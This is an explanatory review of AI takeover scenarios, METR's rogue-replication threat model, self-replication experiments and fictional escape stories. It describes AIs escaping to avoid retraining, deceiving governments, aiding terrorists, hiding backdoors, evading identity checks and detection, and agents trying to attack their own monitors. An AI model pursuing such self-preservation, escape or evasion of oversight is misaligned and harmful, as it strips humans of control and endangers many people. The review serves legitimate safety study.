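The offer is weak because these countries fear depending on the United States, and under the fund they would run an American model on American terms, with no guarantee of access to its successors, whereas they can run Agent-4 on their own machines. Washington also makes the offer after Agent-4's weights are public, so any country can obtain a copy without Agent-4's help or anyone else's. The inspections cover only the countries that agree to them, so auditors can show that Germany is not hosting Agent-4 but can do nothing about the places where it runs openly. Even in Germany, the auditors rely on a fingerprint that Agent-4 can't disguise, and the AI Futures Project concedes in a note that this technology might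 not be good enough in time.

Agent-4 then creates more demand for itself by helping hackers, terrorists and organised criminals. Some governments respond by hiring Agent-4 to fight crime, and crime falls sharply. If people trace a crime back to it, Agent-4 claims someone tricked it into helping. As international tension rises, many host governments let it choose targets for their drones and missiles, and it hides backdoors in military software elsewhere. It also gets a few terrorist groups to start making dangerous viruses. In the same weeks, Deep-2 gains control of much of China's military technology. Neither AI gets into any country's nuclear command system.

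America's lead in compute limits Agent-4 more than the quarantine does. The hosts together have far less compute than the United States, so Agent-4 can't improve as quickly as Elara-3 and expects to fall behind soon. But it can still do enormous harm with the weapons it already has.

### Dividing space

The two misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over the world at 10%, and much of that depends on getting humans to fight each other. They could wait and gather more weapons, but Elara-3 would overtake them. So they try to provoke a crisis, knowing they can fall back on a deal.

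On 4 December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further AI progress in America could justify a nuclear response. The US government is tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 advises against it because the AIs behind them don't fear retaliation the way human leaders would. The United States responds only by destroying much of Iran's drone infrastructure. Agent-4 and Deep-2 decide that they probably can't start a big enough war, and they privately offer Elara-3 a deal.

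Deep-2 and Agent-4 don't care much about Earth and are happy to leave it to Elara-3 in exchange for most of everything else. The AIs settle on 50% of space for Deep-2, 25% for Agent-4 and 25% for Elara-3 to manage on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese government, which is far more powerful than any of Agent-4's hosts. Elara-3 then reports the whole conversation to the White House, which approves the deal. Other governments hear only about an arms-control treaty.

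The AIs design a Consensus-1 like the one in AI 2027 to enforce both the treaty and the secret division of space. Making enough of its special chips will take nearly a year. Until then, people need a cruder way to stop anyone from training a stronger AI.

They shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, because training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly. Before the treaty, 13% of AI compute served outside users, and the companies used most of the rest themselves. If all of the surviving 10% goes to outside users, those users keep about three quarters of their previous capacity. The companies still have to ration access and withdraw their most expensive models, and the economy is in disarray.

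Intelligence agencies must also keep hidden compute below 5% of the world's total. A hidden 5% would be half as much as everyone else is legally running, and its owners would not have cut their cables. The treaty therefore includes intensive surveillance to find secret data centres and any laboratories that could be adding to Agent-4's biological weapons. By spring the first new chips are ready, along with tamper-resistant devices that let auditors confirm that a server isn't training an AI. Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips by the end of 2028, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

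### Can a side with a 10% chance of winning demand 75%?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein uses a standard model from the study of war to ask when humans and AIs would fight. In the model, two sides want the same resources. War gives each side some chance of taking whatever the fighting doesn't destroy, while a deal gives each a fixed share. Because war is destructive, there is always some deal that both sides should prefer. Wars happen when the two sides disagree about who would win, or when they can't trust each other to keep a deal.

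If both sides value space in proportion to how much of it they get, the misaligned AIs, with a 10% chance of winning a war, should accept any share above 10%. Humans should be willing to give up 10% plus whatever share avoiding the war itself is worth to them. To justify giving up 75%, they would have to think the war itself would be as bad for them as losing another 65% of space.

But most people don't value space in proportion to its size. A person who wants to survive and see their grandchildren grow up gains very little from a second billion galaxies. If humans had a 90% chance of winning and war did no damage, they should take the deal as long as a quarter of space was worth at least 90% as much to them as all of it. If the war would also ruin half the value of victory, the threshold drops to 45%, which many people would meet.

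The AI Futures Project relies on this difference. Elara-3 hates the death and destruction of war and, like the people it represents, would accept a smaller share to avoid the risk of losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 want as much of the universe as they can get, so they would accept a serious risk of destruction for a small chance of having it all. They also know that if they do nothing, the United States will make them irrelevant.

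This explains why humans might accept 25%, but not why they have to, because the AIs should also prefer a 20% share to a war they expect to lose nine times out of ten. Their threat to attack is believable if the alternative is no deal, since waiting gets them nothing, but much less so if the alternative is a smaller deal. The 10% estimate also dates from before the United States declined to escalate, so their real chance was probably lower when they made the offer. The scenario never describes the negotiations, which could easily have produced a 10/5/85 split instead of 50/25/25.

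*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes the simple version of this idea, in which humanity offers an AI with an x% chance of takeover slightly more than x% of the future. The essay gives reasons to doubt that this would work so neatly. People alive today can't commit the resources of the far future, and many of them might not believe that the AI is dangerous enough to justify the offer. A distrustful AI would also want a larger share to make up for the chance that humans cheat. On these numbers, a promise of 75% would beat a 10% chance of victory even if the AIs thought there was only about a one-in-seven chance of receiving it. Distrust could therefore explain a very generous offer, but Consensus-1 exists to remove that distrust. Once it is part of the deal, the humans shouldn't also have to offer a larger share to make up for distrust.

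Another problem, which a reader raised on the AI Futures Project's blog, is that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to reveal weapons they have been hiding to make their threat believable. The author replied that they lose little by doing so, since they plan to strike at once if the talks fail, and Elara-3 couldn't disarm them in time. That answer works only if they are ready to attack that day. The plan to strike at once also means that Elara-3 can't stall until it is strong enough to win easily, which would otherwise be its best move.

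Even if everyone agrees on terms, the deal may not last, because the balance of power is changing quickly. Goldstein argues that this is a particular danger with AI, since a side that expects to become much stronger can't credibly promise to keep to the terms later. He recommends capping increases in AI capabilities, and the treaty does this by turning off the data centres. The pause protects the misaligned AIs at least as much as it protects humans, because the AIs are the ones about to fall behind. Goldstein also worries that AIs might have no territory or cities, and so no obvious borders on which the two sides could agree. Here they can use the border between Earth and the rest of space, which is easier to agree on because they want different places.

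People might have had to concede far less in a deal made a few months earlier. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes bargaining with misaligned AIs while they still have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control. People could compensate such an AI for revealing its misalignment, stopping its sabotage of research and helping to make its successors safe. Redwood thinks an AI's chance of gaining control rises sharply once it can do all of AI research by itself. Agent-4 is past that point when the memo appears, so people would have had to approach Agent-3 or Neuro-2 instead.

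Those earlier AIs might not have believed the offer, because their developers could feed them false information about almost anything. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* treats this as a major obstacle to credible promises. Agent-4 has less of this problem by December, because it runs in more than a dozen countries and can check what is happening in the outside world. It is therefore easier to bargain with, though also harder to stop.

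How much an AI would demand in a deal also depends on its preferences. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* points out that some AIs might care less and less about each extra galaxy, in which case people could satisfy them with a tiny fraction of the universe. In this scenario, the humans are the ones who are easily satisfied, and they get the smaller share.

### How rival AIs affect containment

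The author concludes that companies in a close race have even less room to slow down, and that they release powerful models sooner because they need the income, which gives the public and the government an earlier look at what AI can do. The author adds that having more leading models raises both the chance that at least one is aligned and the chance that at least one is not.

The AI Futures Project doesn't claim to know which side this favours. An aligned AI can tell the truth about itself, while a misaligned one has to keep a false story consistent. If people work out which AI is which, they can also give the aligned one most of the compute. But a misaligned AI can break laws and hurt people without permission, and concentrate on whatever kind of attack is hardest to defend against. The author thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would eventually have won this way if Elara-3 had not been about to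 overtake them.

Elara-3 makes Agent-4 easier to contain inside the United States. It helps judge Agent-4, gives the President a replacement for it, and later warns the government against ignoring the AIs' threats. Abroad, competition makes containment harder. Deep-1 shelters Agent-4 and helps it mislead the Chinese government, and other countries take Agent-4 in because they fear Elara-3's owners. A second AI might therefore help a company shut down the first but make it harder for the world to do so.

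All this assumes that two misaligned AIs can trust each other. Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* had argued that there would probably be several leading American companies, as this scenario assumes, but that cooperation between rival AIs looked difficult. A blog reader made a related point about the merger at DeepCent, asking why Agent-4, which is much smarter than Deep-1, wouldn't take over the partnership as soon as it had enough copies running.

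The author replies on the AI Futures Project's blog that DeepCent's staff still decide which models run on their servers, and they trust Deep-1 more than an American import. Deep-1 could persuade them to shut Agent-4 down if it had to. Deep-1 is also desperate, because the American models will otherwise outgrow it, and Agent-4 refuses to help without a full partnership. The author concedes that Deep-1 should have moved more cautiously and says the merger is abrupt partly to keep the story short.

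### Too fast and too hopeful?

Kokotajlo likes the scenario and admits that Agent-4 should have resisted in AI 2027. But he finds its path from months of geopolitical upheaval to a grand treaty a bit too fast and optimistic. The United States might have kept racing and won outright, or there might have been a third world war. He takes the story seriously partly because similar things often happen in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises. This is modest support because the same group designs those exercises and many of the same assumptions go into them.

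The author also acknowledges choosing the happier branch, in which the deal holds, largely because it was easier to model. The deal could plausibly have collapsed, and the AIs would then have attacked. Two attempts to end the story differently from AI 2027 ran into problems, and the final ending is surprisingly close to that scenario's. The author doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something about the world or a lack of imagination, and admits to taking Consensus-1 from AI 2027.

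A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog also thought that the public would forget four hospital deaths within days and that it might take 10,000 to change policy. The author replied that job losses also alarm the public in the story, and that its most forceful measures come from the President, who doesn't need public enthusiasm. But the author considers it quite possible that the real government would do too little. In that case, Agent-4 might never face a shutdown order and would have no reason to escape.

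Another reader expected countries to attack chip production long before they signed a treaty. The author had estimated in a longer draft that cyberattacks would slow AI progress by about 10%, but the reader thought attacks on power supplies and staff could slow it much more. Agent-4 and Deep-2 make their deal because Elara-3 is about to overtake them. If sabotage delayed that by another six months, they might prefer to keep arming.

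A third asked why other countries would sign a treaty in which America gives up its lead for no visible reason. The author thinks they would be suspicious but sign anyway, because the alternatives are war or American superintelligence. The author's other reason is that three AIs with superhuman powers of persuasion are all telling them to sign, though consent obtained that way doesn't count for much.

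### Contained or partial?

This is arguably a contained takeover. Agent-4 and Deep-2 want everything and have the weapons to kill a great many people, but they end up with uninhabited places. Humans keep Earth and go on to settle galaxies.

But after 2028 nobody stops the AIs from operating freely. They have a permanent right to three quarters of space and an enforcer they helped design, which makes this a partial takeover. It is much larger than the one in AI 2027's slowdown ending, where the American side keeps most of space. Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies, not for humanity as a whole. It also helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, whose own AIs had betrayed them.

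Human control of Earth is less secure than the division suggests. Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and two of its three designers were misaligned. One reader on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that the officials supposedly in charge would be unable to check its decisions and could only approve them. If Elara-3 had also been pretending to be loyal, the same treaty would have given the AIs everything. Readers learn that its loyalty is real, but the President had only ambiguous tests and some encouraging results since then.

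## METR's analysis of AI agents that copy themselves across the internet

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 variant, the escaped Agent-4 relies on governments to host it. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a November 2024 post by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examines how far an AI could spread without such a host. METR looked for a step in rogue replication that would reliably stop a growing population of rogue AIs, and found none.

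### From a benchmark to a threat model

The idea began as a way of measuring models. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), an earlier METR paper, defined autonomous replication and adaptation as how well an AI can make money, buy computing power, run more copies of itself and cope with obstacles. The definition doesn't require the AI to steal its own weights, because METR wanted a test that would still be informative if the weights had already been leaked or stolen.

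The 2024 post turned this ability into a sequence of events:

1. The weights get out. A thief or an employee could take them, the developer could publish them, or the AI could copy them out itself.
2. Agents obtain compute. They earn money, honestly or by crime, and spend it on chips.
3. Their numbers grow. Say an agent costs $1 an hour to run and earns $2. It can pay for itself and one copy, and if the copy does equally well, the two of them can pay for four.
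4. They avoid shutdown by spreading across many small, hidden clusters of chips.
5. They do damage at scale, for instance through large numbers of cyberattacks.

For any model whose developer publishes the weights, the first step is complete on the day of release.

### How much compute could fraud pay for?

METR tested the second and third steps on one type of crime, in which fraudsters email a company, posing as a colleague or supplier, and ask for a payment. METR estimated that rogue AIs would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of that market.

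METR's analysis put the threshold for dangerous scale at computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s. At that price, 10,000 would cost about $220 million to $350 million a year, which a twentieth of the proceeds from one kind of fraud could roughly cover.

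METR also converted the number of chips into human-equivalents, the number of people who could do the same amount of work. A simple version of the calculation shows that the result depends on the model and how efficiently it runs. A chip can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. If each chip runs one copy of the AI at human speed and skill, 10,000 chips do the work of about 44,000 people. If the model is so large that each copy needs eight chips, the figure falls to about 5,500. If each chip can run ten copies at once, it rises to about 440,000.

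The 5% is an assumption, not a forecast, and figures for criminal income are poor. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* found estimates of total damage ranging from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. But income on the assumed scale has a precedent. *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024), an essay by a security specialist who is very sceptical of AI takeover, cites estimates that North Korea stole $600 million to $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022. Rohlf thought agents could probably cover their running costs with honest work such as freelance programming, though not the cost of training new models.

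### No decisive barrier, and no agreement either

A rogue AI with money may still be unable to get chips, because it has no legal identity and a cloud provider may ask for one. METR thought competent agents could get past basic checks by using front companies, or avoid the large providers by buying gaming chips from shops. It estimated that gaming chips made up about a tenth of the compute then available for running AI models.

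The authorities would then have to find the agents. METR consulted experts and concluded that a scattered network of clusters could stay mostly hidden if the agents competently used existing anonymity methods. Shutting down all the hidden clusters looked impractical.

METR's researchers found no decisive barrier, but they disagreed about whether agents weaker than skilled professionals would ever reach 10,000 H100s. Many small losses can stop a population just as well as one large obstacle. Suppose a hidden cluster earns enough to start a new one every two months. If the police close each cluster after three months on average, it leaves one and a half successors and the population grows, but if they close it after one month, it leaves half a successor and the population dies out. Two people who agree about almost every other detail of the threat could therefore expect opposite results because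 they disagree about how quickly the police would close clusters.

Weak agents would also make more mistakes, and each mistake could lead investigators to a cluster. They would compete with human criminals who use the same models and also have bank accounts and legal identities. But the threat of prison would not deter the agents, which Rohlf considers a weakness in how governments fight online crime.

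METR gave the threat lower priority than others because an AI able to support itself after escaping could probably also do dangerous things inside the company that already gives it compute and access to its systems. By late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) listed its main work as measuring capabilities, studying how well monitoring works, and assessing the risk of losing control at each company, with no separate programme on rogue replication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) then examined rogue deployments inside AI companies.

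### Could people shut them down?

The dispute over shutdown predates METR's post. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, a forum post from May 2024, argued that a self-copying AI would be impossible to eradicate once it could adapt to attempts to stop it. Someone could always download the weights and restart it, or a copy could lie dormant on a private computer, and a single surviving copy could spread again. The author gave a 60% chance that such replication would begin an irreversible loss of control, reasoning that selection would favour the agents best at preserving themselves.

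A commenter on *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* took almost the opposite view, arguing that rogue AIs would live on the fringes of society and spend much of their effort evading people. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with a tiny fraction of the compute. Meanwhile, people would be giving millions of other AIs, some of them perhaps misaligned, legitimate access to sensitive work. The commenter thought that replication was a useful benchmark because it was concrete and easy to measure, but that people had started to treat it as the danger itself.

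Critics of the threat model also argued that governments may be unable to stop agents from committing crimes but could still intervene when the agents spend the proceeds on chips, because there are far fewer chip sellers than fraud victims. The agents also become easier to find as they multiply, since a hundred thousand of them have to buy a lot of hardware and electricity, while a hundred might go unnoticed.

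The reply was that chips were much less tightly controlled than this assumes. Large numbers of untracked gaming and data-centre chips were already in circulation, and one participant in the debate had rented 24 H100s the week before without any identity check. If one group of countries tightened controls, others could attract business by staying lax. A large population of agents could also split into hundreds of cells that share no accounts or methods, so that finding one wouldn't lead investigators to the next. Police and armies have rarely managed to eliminate insurgencies and hacker networks organised like this.

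The size of the model limits how small these cells can be, so a frontier model is much harder to hide than a small one. In one rough calculation from the debate, a 10-terabyte model is spread over 20 servers with eight H100s each. The model could run over ordinary data-centre internet, but the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data and reach only 20–25% of their capacity. Just holding the same model's weights on gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory would take more than 400 cards.

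The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Defenders of the threat model conceded that the world could probably shut rogue AIs out of most of the chip supply, and that the AIs' position would get worse as sellers took more care over new chips. They claimed only that AIs of roughly human ability would be hard to remove completely, while their critics mostly argued that such AIs would stay weak. Both claims can be true, in which case people would have contained the AIs without neutralising them, and would have to keep containing them indefinitely, along with any better model that leaked later. Nobody in this debate thought that switching off the internet was an attractive solution.

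### What tests found about each ability

In 2024 much of this was speculation about future models. Researchers have since tested most of the steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a set of 65 tasks around four abilities that an AI would need, and gave them to seven leading models. AISI's *RepliBench*, from 2025, reported uneven results:

- Obtaining weights: models could copy weights to another server when security was weak, but struggled against more realistic defences.
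- Obtaining resources: they were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, and had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. All of them failed an identity check that asked for a selfie and a matching identity card.
- Replicating onto compute: they struggled to set up working copies of themselves across a network.
- Persistence: they struggled to build deployments that would last.

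The best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but on only 9 in the hardest versions of the tasks. AISI expected the identity check to become a weaker obstacle soon, because image generators had improved since the test.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models were still better at the early steps, getting money and compute, than at installing copies and keeping access to them. The tests use simplified tasks, and a real agent would have to complete the full versions in sequence without anyone noticing.

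Autonomous replication is difficult partly because an agent living on its own has to keep working for weeks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, noted that GPT-5 could complete software tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes half the time, far short of the weeks that seemed necessary. But Air and colleagues cite a later METR estimate that this task length doubles roughly every four months. Sixteen months of doubling at that rate would bring it to about 36 hours, nearly a full working week, by December 2026.

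### Copying from start to finish

A model that passes each test separately may still fail to complete all the steps in a row. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt at the whole sequence in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. According to Air and colleagues, a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba succeeded in 70% of the trials, but the researchers had given it access to the target machine.

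Air and colleagues at the safety organisation Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into a machine by finding a flaw in a web application and extracting a password, then copy a model's weights to the machine and run the model. A trial succeeded if the new copy answered questions. Claude and GPT copied Qwen's weights because they run on their developers' servers and couldn't copy their own.

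| Model | Weights copied | Trials that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |

These rates exclude trials in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time and the larger Qwen model about 60% of the time, but the refusals were inconsistent and often depended on how the researchers described the task.

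The copies could also copy themselves. Given a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw each time. The last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment.

The targets were easy, though. Each had a stored password, suitable chips, one deliberate flaw and no defences, and the agent knew the address of the next machine. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with good enough chips is probably the main obstacle in the real world. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warns that people will soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly".

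Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, on a network more like an office's. The network was isolated and had 33 machines running Linux, Windows or the software of small connected devices. Over 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. It installed its own language model on machines with a suitable chip, and copies on weaker machines sent their queries to those models, so there was no central server for defenders to switch off. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings.

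### Stolen chips and the argument about payment

These experiments weaken the argument that governments can stop rogue AIs when the AIs pay for compute, since an agent that breaks into machines doesn't pay. They also make METR's fraud calculation less important, because a population of agents running on stolen chips can grow without income. The population's size depends instead on how many machines with good chips are open to attack and how quickly their owners notice the break-ins.

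Rohlf explains that worms could once infect a large share of the internet within hours, but became rarer as companies fixed flaws faster, defenders learned to respond together, and the machines on the internet became less alike. That variety gives much less protection against a worm that works out a new attack for each machine. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that isolating machines, cancelling stolen passwords and fixing flaws would still cut the paths along which Guan and colleagues' worm spreads. The paper considers the experiment stronger evidence that AI worms can adapt than that they can hide, because the researchers deliberately left out stealth.

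Detection is possible in principle, because copying a model means moving a very large file and then running expensive chips hard, but AI companies and their customers do both all the time. Air and colleagues also note that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of 10 days to discover an intrusion. An agent could attract less attention by working slowly, as the forum post *Adaptive agentic worms are here* observes, though this would also slow its spread and give defenders more time. The post also reports that some of the worm's agents tried to edit a list of protected machines so they could attack the ones monitoring the experiment, but the safeguards stopped them.

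### Who would start it?

Most of these tests measure whether a model can copy itself when someone tells it to. AISI had seen no model try to do so spontaneously by the end of 2025, but some experiments have produced attempts under special conditions. In one, cited by Air and colleagues, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity, the model tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group.

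A rogue population could form even if no AI had such a motive. A criminal could release a self-copying agent to make money and then lose track of it, which is how most of the rogue AIs begin in the Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional story about this threat. Publicly available models can already copy themselves, and Air and colleagues estimate that the smaller ones need a single chip costing $1 to $2 an hour. One commenter on *Adaptive agentic worms are here* gave an 80% chance that AI worms would appear outside the laboratory by the end of 2027. The commenter expected the damage to resemble that of ordinary ransomware, because small models on poorly secured machines could not realistically overtake the leading companies.

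Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies have moved in the same direction as METR's priorities. Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the policy's thresholds for stricter safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. Test scores were rising steeply when the companies made these changes, so they can't have made them because they believed models were unable to replicate. The changes make sense only if the companies expect that rogue copies would stay weak or that people could contain them.

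## The Rogue Replication Timeline and earlier stories of escaped AI

METR's researchers disagreed about whether rogue AIs would ever become numerous. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), Alvin Ånestrand assumes they will, and works out what a world with a million of them would be like. Ånestrand took ideas from four earlier stories about escaped AIs, which differ in whether people notice the escape, how capable the AI is, and whether it can keep improving itself afterwards.

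### Four earlier escapes

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond imagines several weak AI agents leaking onto the internet between 2024 and 2027. They spread malware that reminds experts of the Morris worm, which disabled thousands of computers in 1988. The agents are far too weak to destroy the world, and people adapt. Governments rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications, websites shut out bots, and much conversation moves to secure channels that admit only verified humans. But the American government can't keep up with the wider changes AI brings, and by the 2040s private companies and walled cities do most of its work. Around 2045, engineers in one of these cities finish training a superintelligence, and nobody is left who could stop them from turning it on.

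*Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, a short story from December 2023, has a much stronger AI and a far shorter timeline. On 26 December 2024, the head of Google DeepMind announces that its most advanced model escaped over the weekend by manipulating employees and exploiting unknown software flaws. It is running without permission in at least seven Google data centres, and perhaps elsewhere. Within days the AI, which calls itself ALICE, is defrauding people of millions of dollars, threatening others into delivering raw materials, and attacking public infrastructure. Some people riot and others worship it. An adviser tells the head of a week-old federal institute that ALICE is probably smarter than anyone who has ever lived but still needs more compute to improve itself reliably, so it may want to trade. The story ends as ALICE calls the President with demands.

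Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, from early 2025, ends in a full takeover. An AI called U3 gets past its developer's monitoring, gives itself to foreign spies and slips onto the internet unnoticed through a poorly secured server. The escaped copies work with the U3 still inside the company, so it can keep using the company's chips to improve itself. U3 designs a weapon from mirror life, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of normal ones, and gets scientists to run the tests by telling them they are working on a cure for Alzheimer's disease. After stirring up a conflict between the United States and China, it releases pathogens in 30 major cities. It has already vaccinated criminal gangs and cults, who build its industrial bases while civilisation collapses. It offers the other survivors vaccines if they surrender.

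Clippy, the AI in Gwern Branwen's 2022 story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, has no copy inside a company to help it. It raises money through a cryptocurrency scheme, gets past cloud providers' identity checks, and uses a flaw in the Linux operating system to take over a billion devices, which gives it enough hardware to train a smarter version of itself. Governments try to lock down the internet, but only law-abiding companies switch off, which causes a global recession and leaves most of Clippy's network running. Within a month of first appearing, Clippy destroys humanity with self-copying nanomachines.

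| Story | Do people notice the escape? | How capable is the AI? | Can it improve itself after escaping? | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI and Leviathan* | Yes | Weak | Very little | Some states adapt and others fail |
| *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* | Yes, within days | Smarter than any human | Probably, but it needs more compute | Open |
| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* | No | Superhuman | Yes, inside the company | The AI wins |
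| *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* | Not until too late | Soon superhuman | Yes, on hacked devices | The AI wins |

The AI wins in the two stories where it escapes unnoticed and can easily go on improving. These advantages tend to come together because a more capable AI is also better at hiding, so the stories don't show which one matters more. ALICE would have been a useful test because it is a strong AI that people notice almost at once, but the story stops before the outcome.

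Readers of *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* disagreed about what would have happened next. One thought ALICE was stalling, because people had discovered it before it could defend itself. Another saw no reason for it to trade, since it could copy itself to tens of millions of ordinary devices and start wars from there. When someone else asked why nobody had shut ALICE down, another commenter answered that it had recruited so many human helpers that the government no longer had a monopoly on force, and that quick action could have prevented this.

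Ånestrand's timeline includes both kinds of detected escape. Weak AIs spread first, as in Hammond's story, and a strong one escapes more than a year later.

### From 100,000 rogue AIs to a million

Ånestrand writes a blog on AI forecasting and, according to *Anticipating AI*, co-founded an AI safety group in Gothenburg in 2023. The Rogue Replication Timeline diverges from AI 2027 in mid-2026. The first model able to copy itself across the cloud appears early that year, but the spread begins about six months later, when a developer publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model. No AI has to escape, because some people run the model without adequate safeguards and others deliberately release copies to multiply, usually with a mission and some starting cryptocurrency.

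By November 2026 about 100,000 copies are running, with four kinds of aim:

| Aim | Share | Copies | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 70% | 70,000 | Earn income, legally or not, and buy more compute |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 | Spy, spread propaganda and attack infrastructure for states |
| Miscellaneous | 7% | 7,000 | Anything from helping strangers to spreading a message |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 | Try to cause as much harm as they can |

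The money-makers are the largest group because they start with resources from people and do little except grow. Many still pay part of their income to whoever released them. Ånestrand counts these as rogue because nobody controls them any longer, even if they follow their original instructions.

Some destructive AIs come from malicious people, and others from curious people who wanted to see what an AI would do if told to end humanity. The AIs attack power grids, ports and water plants, but they hack only about as well as human professionals and mostly fail. They have more success against targets that human attackers usually ignore, such as disaster relief, because the defences there are weaker, and poorer countries suffer most from the attacks.

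None of these AIs can improve itself much. They can fine-tune a model or write better software around it, but they don't have the compute to train a successor, and even the leading companies can't yet automate AI research. To become much more capable, they need someone to leak a better model.

That happens in early 2027. China steals Agent-2 from OpenBrain, as it does in AI 2027, and the US government responds by letting its copies of Agent-2 carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Some of these copies rent servers from commercial cloud companies. One company notices several accounts paying in cryptocurrency for unusually heavy workloads and realises that the customer may be an advanced AI. If the company told the authorities, they would probably confiscate the AI and pay nothing for it, so either the company or one of its employees copies the weights and sells access on the dark web. Other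 people persuade copies of Agent-2 to hand over their weights.

Within a month anyone with enough compute can run Agent-2, which soon replaces most of the weaker rogue AIs. By April there are about a million rogue AIs.

Detection makes matters worse in the Rogue Replication Timeline because the people who spot the AI spread it, which is a sensible response to their incentives. A reward for reporting suspicious customers might have kept Agent-2 off the market for a while, although the copies that gave away their own weights would still have made it available.

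### Why governments leave most of them running

Governments in Ånestrand's timeline assemble teams to track rogue AIs and shut them down. OpenBrain and other leading companies help, using their own, stronger models. The world is already dividing into two camps over the response, with American AIs assisting American allies and Chinese AIs assisting China's partners.

The teams start with the AIs doing the most damage, which is partly why only 3% of rogue AIs are destructive. The share would presumably be higher if the teams pursued all rogue AIs equally hard. It never falls to zero because some destructive AIs are very good at hiding and AIs from the other three groups keep turning destructive.

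The teams can't remove all of them, because they would have to shut down most of the world's data centres. A rogue AI that rents its servers looks much like any other customer, and hospitals, banks and shops use the same data centres. A hundred thousand copies that mostly do freelance work and petty fraud don't do enough harm to justify a shutdown. An AI that threatened everyone's lives would, and in the AI Futures Project's 2026 variant governments do switch off about 90% of AI compute.

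In the Rogue Replication Timeline, by early 2027 many countries have made it a crime to pay or help a rogue AI, and cloud companies must thoroughly check their customers' identities. Providers that earn a lot from rogue customers object. The AIs get around the checks by hacking, stealing identities, inventing people, or paying and deceiving humans to rent servers for them. Most of the rules were written when the AIs were less capable, and Agent-2 can overcome them. Some countries don't enforce any rules because they want the extra workers.

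Model size is the more important limit. When a reader on LessWrong suggested that the rogue AIs' influence should be greater, Ånestrand replied that Agent-2 is too large for the population to exceed a few million. Replacing a small model with Agent-2 therefore gives the rogue AIs better workers but fewer of them for the same number of chips.

A reader of the timeline thought that rogue AIs would put more effort into winning human followers, some of whom might form cult-like groups. Ånestrand replied that this was worth exploring and pointed to the story's AI rights movement. By April 2027 the movement has a few million human activists and several hundred thousand rogue AIs, and a fifth of the public supports some legal rights for AIs. It is unclear why so many rogue AIs would have resources to spare for politics if there are only a million of them and nearly all exist to make money or attack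 other countries.

### Agent-4's escape and the two half-worlds

Conditions get worse through the middle of 2027. A terrorist group uses a small cluster of Agent-2 copies to design a pathogen, planning to hold millions of people to ransom, but poor laboratory equipment delays the work for months. Countries hastily set up international monitoring as the rogue population reaches 1.7 million. In August an engineered pandemic breaks out, and Ånestrand leaves open whether it came from the terrorists or from careless research.

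In October, OpenBrain is preparing to replace Agent-4 with a safer AI. Agent-4 lets this happen in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, but in the Rogue Replication Timeline it notices the plan and escapes. It copies itself across many computers and starts building a successor, Agent-5. People know about the escape but can't reverse it.

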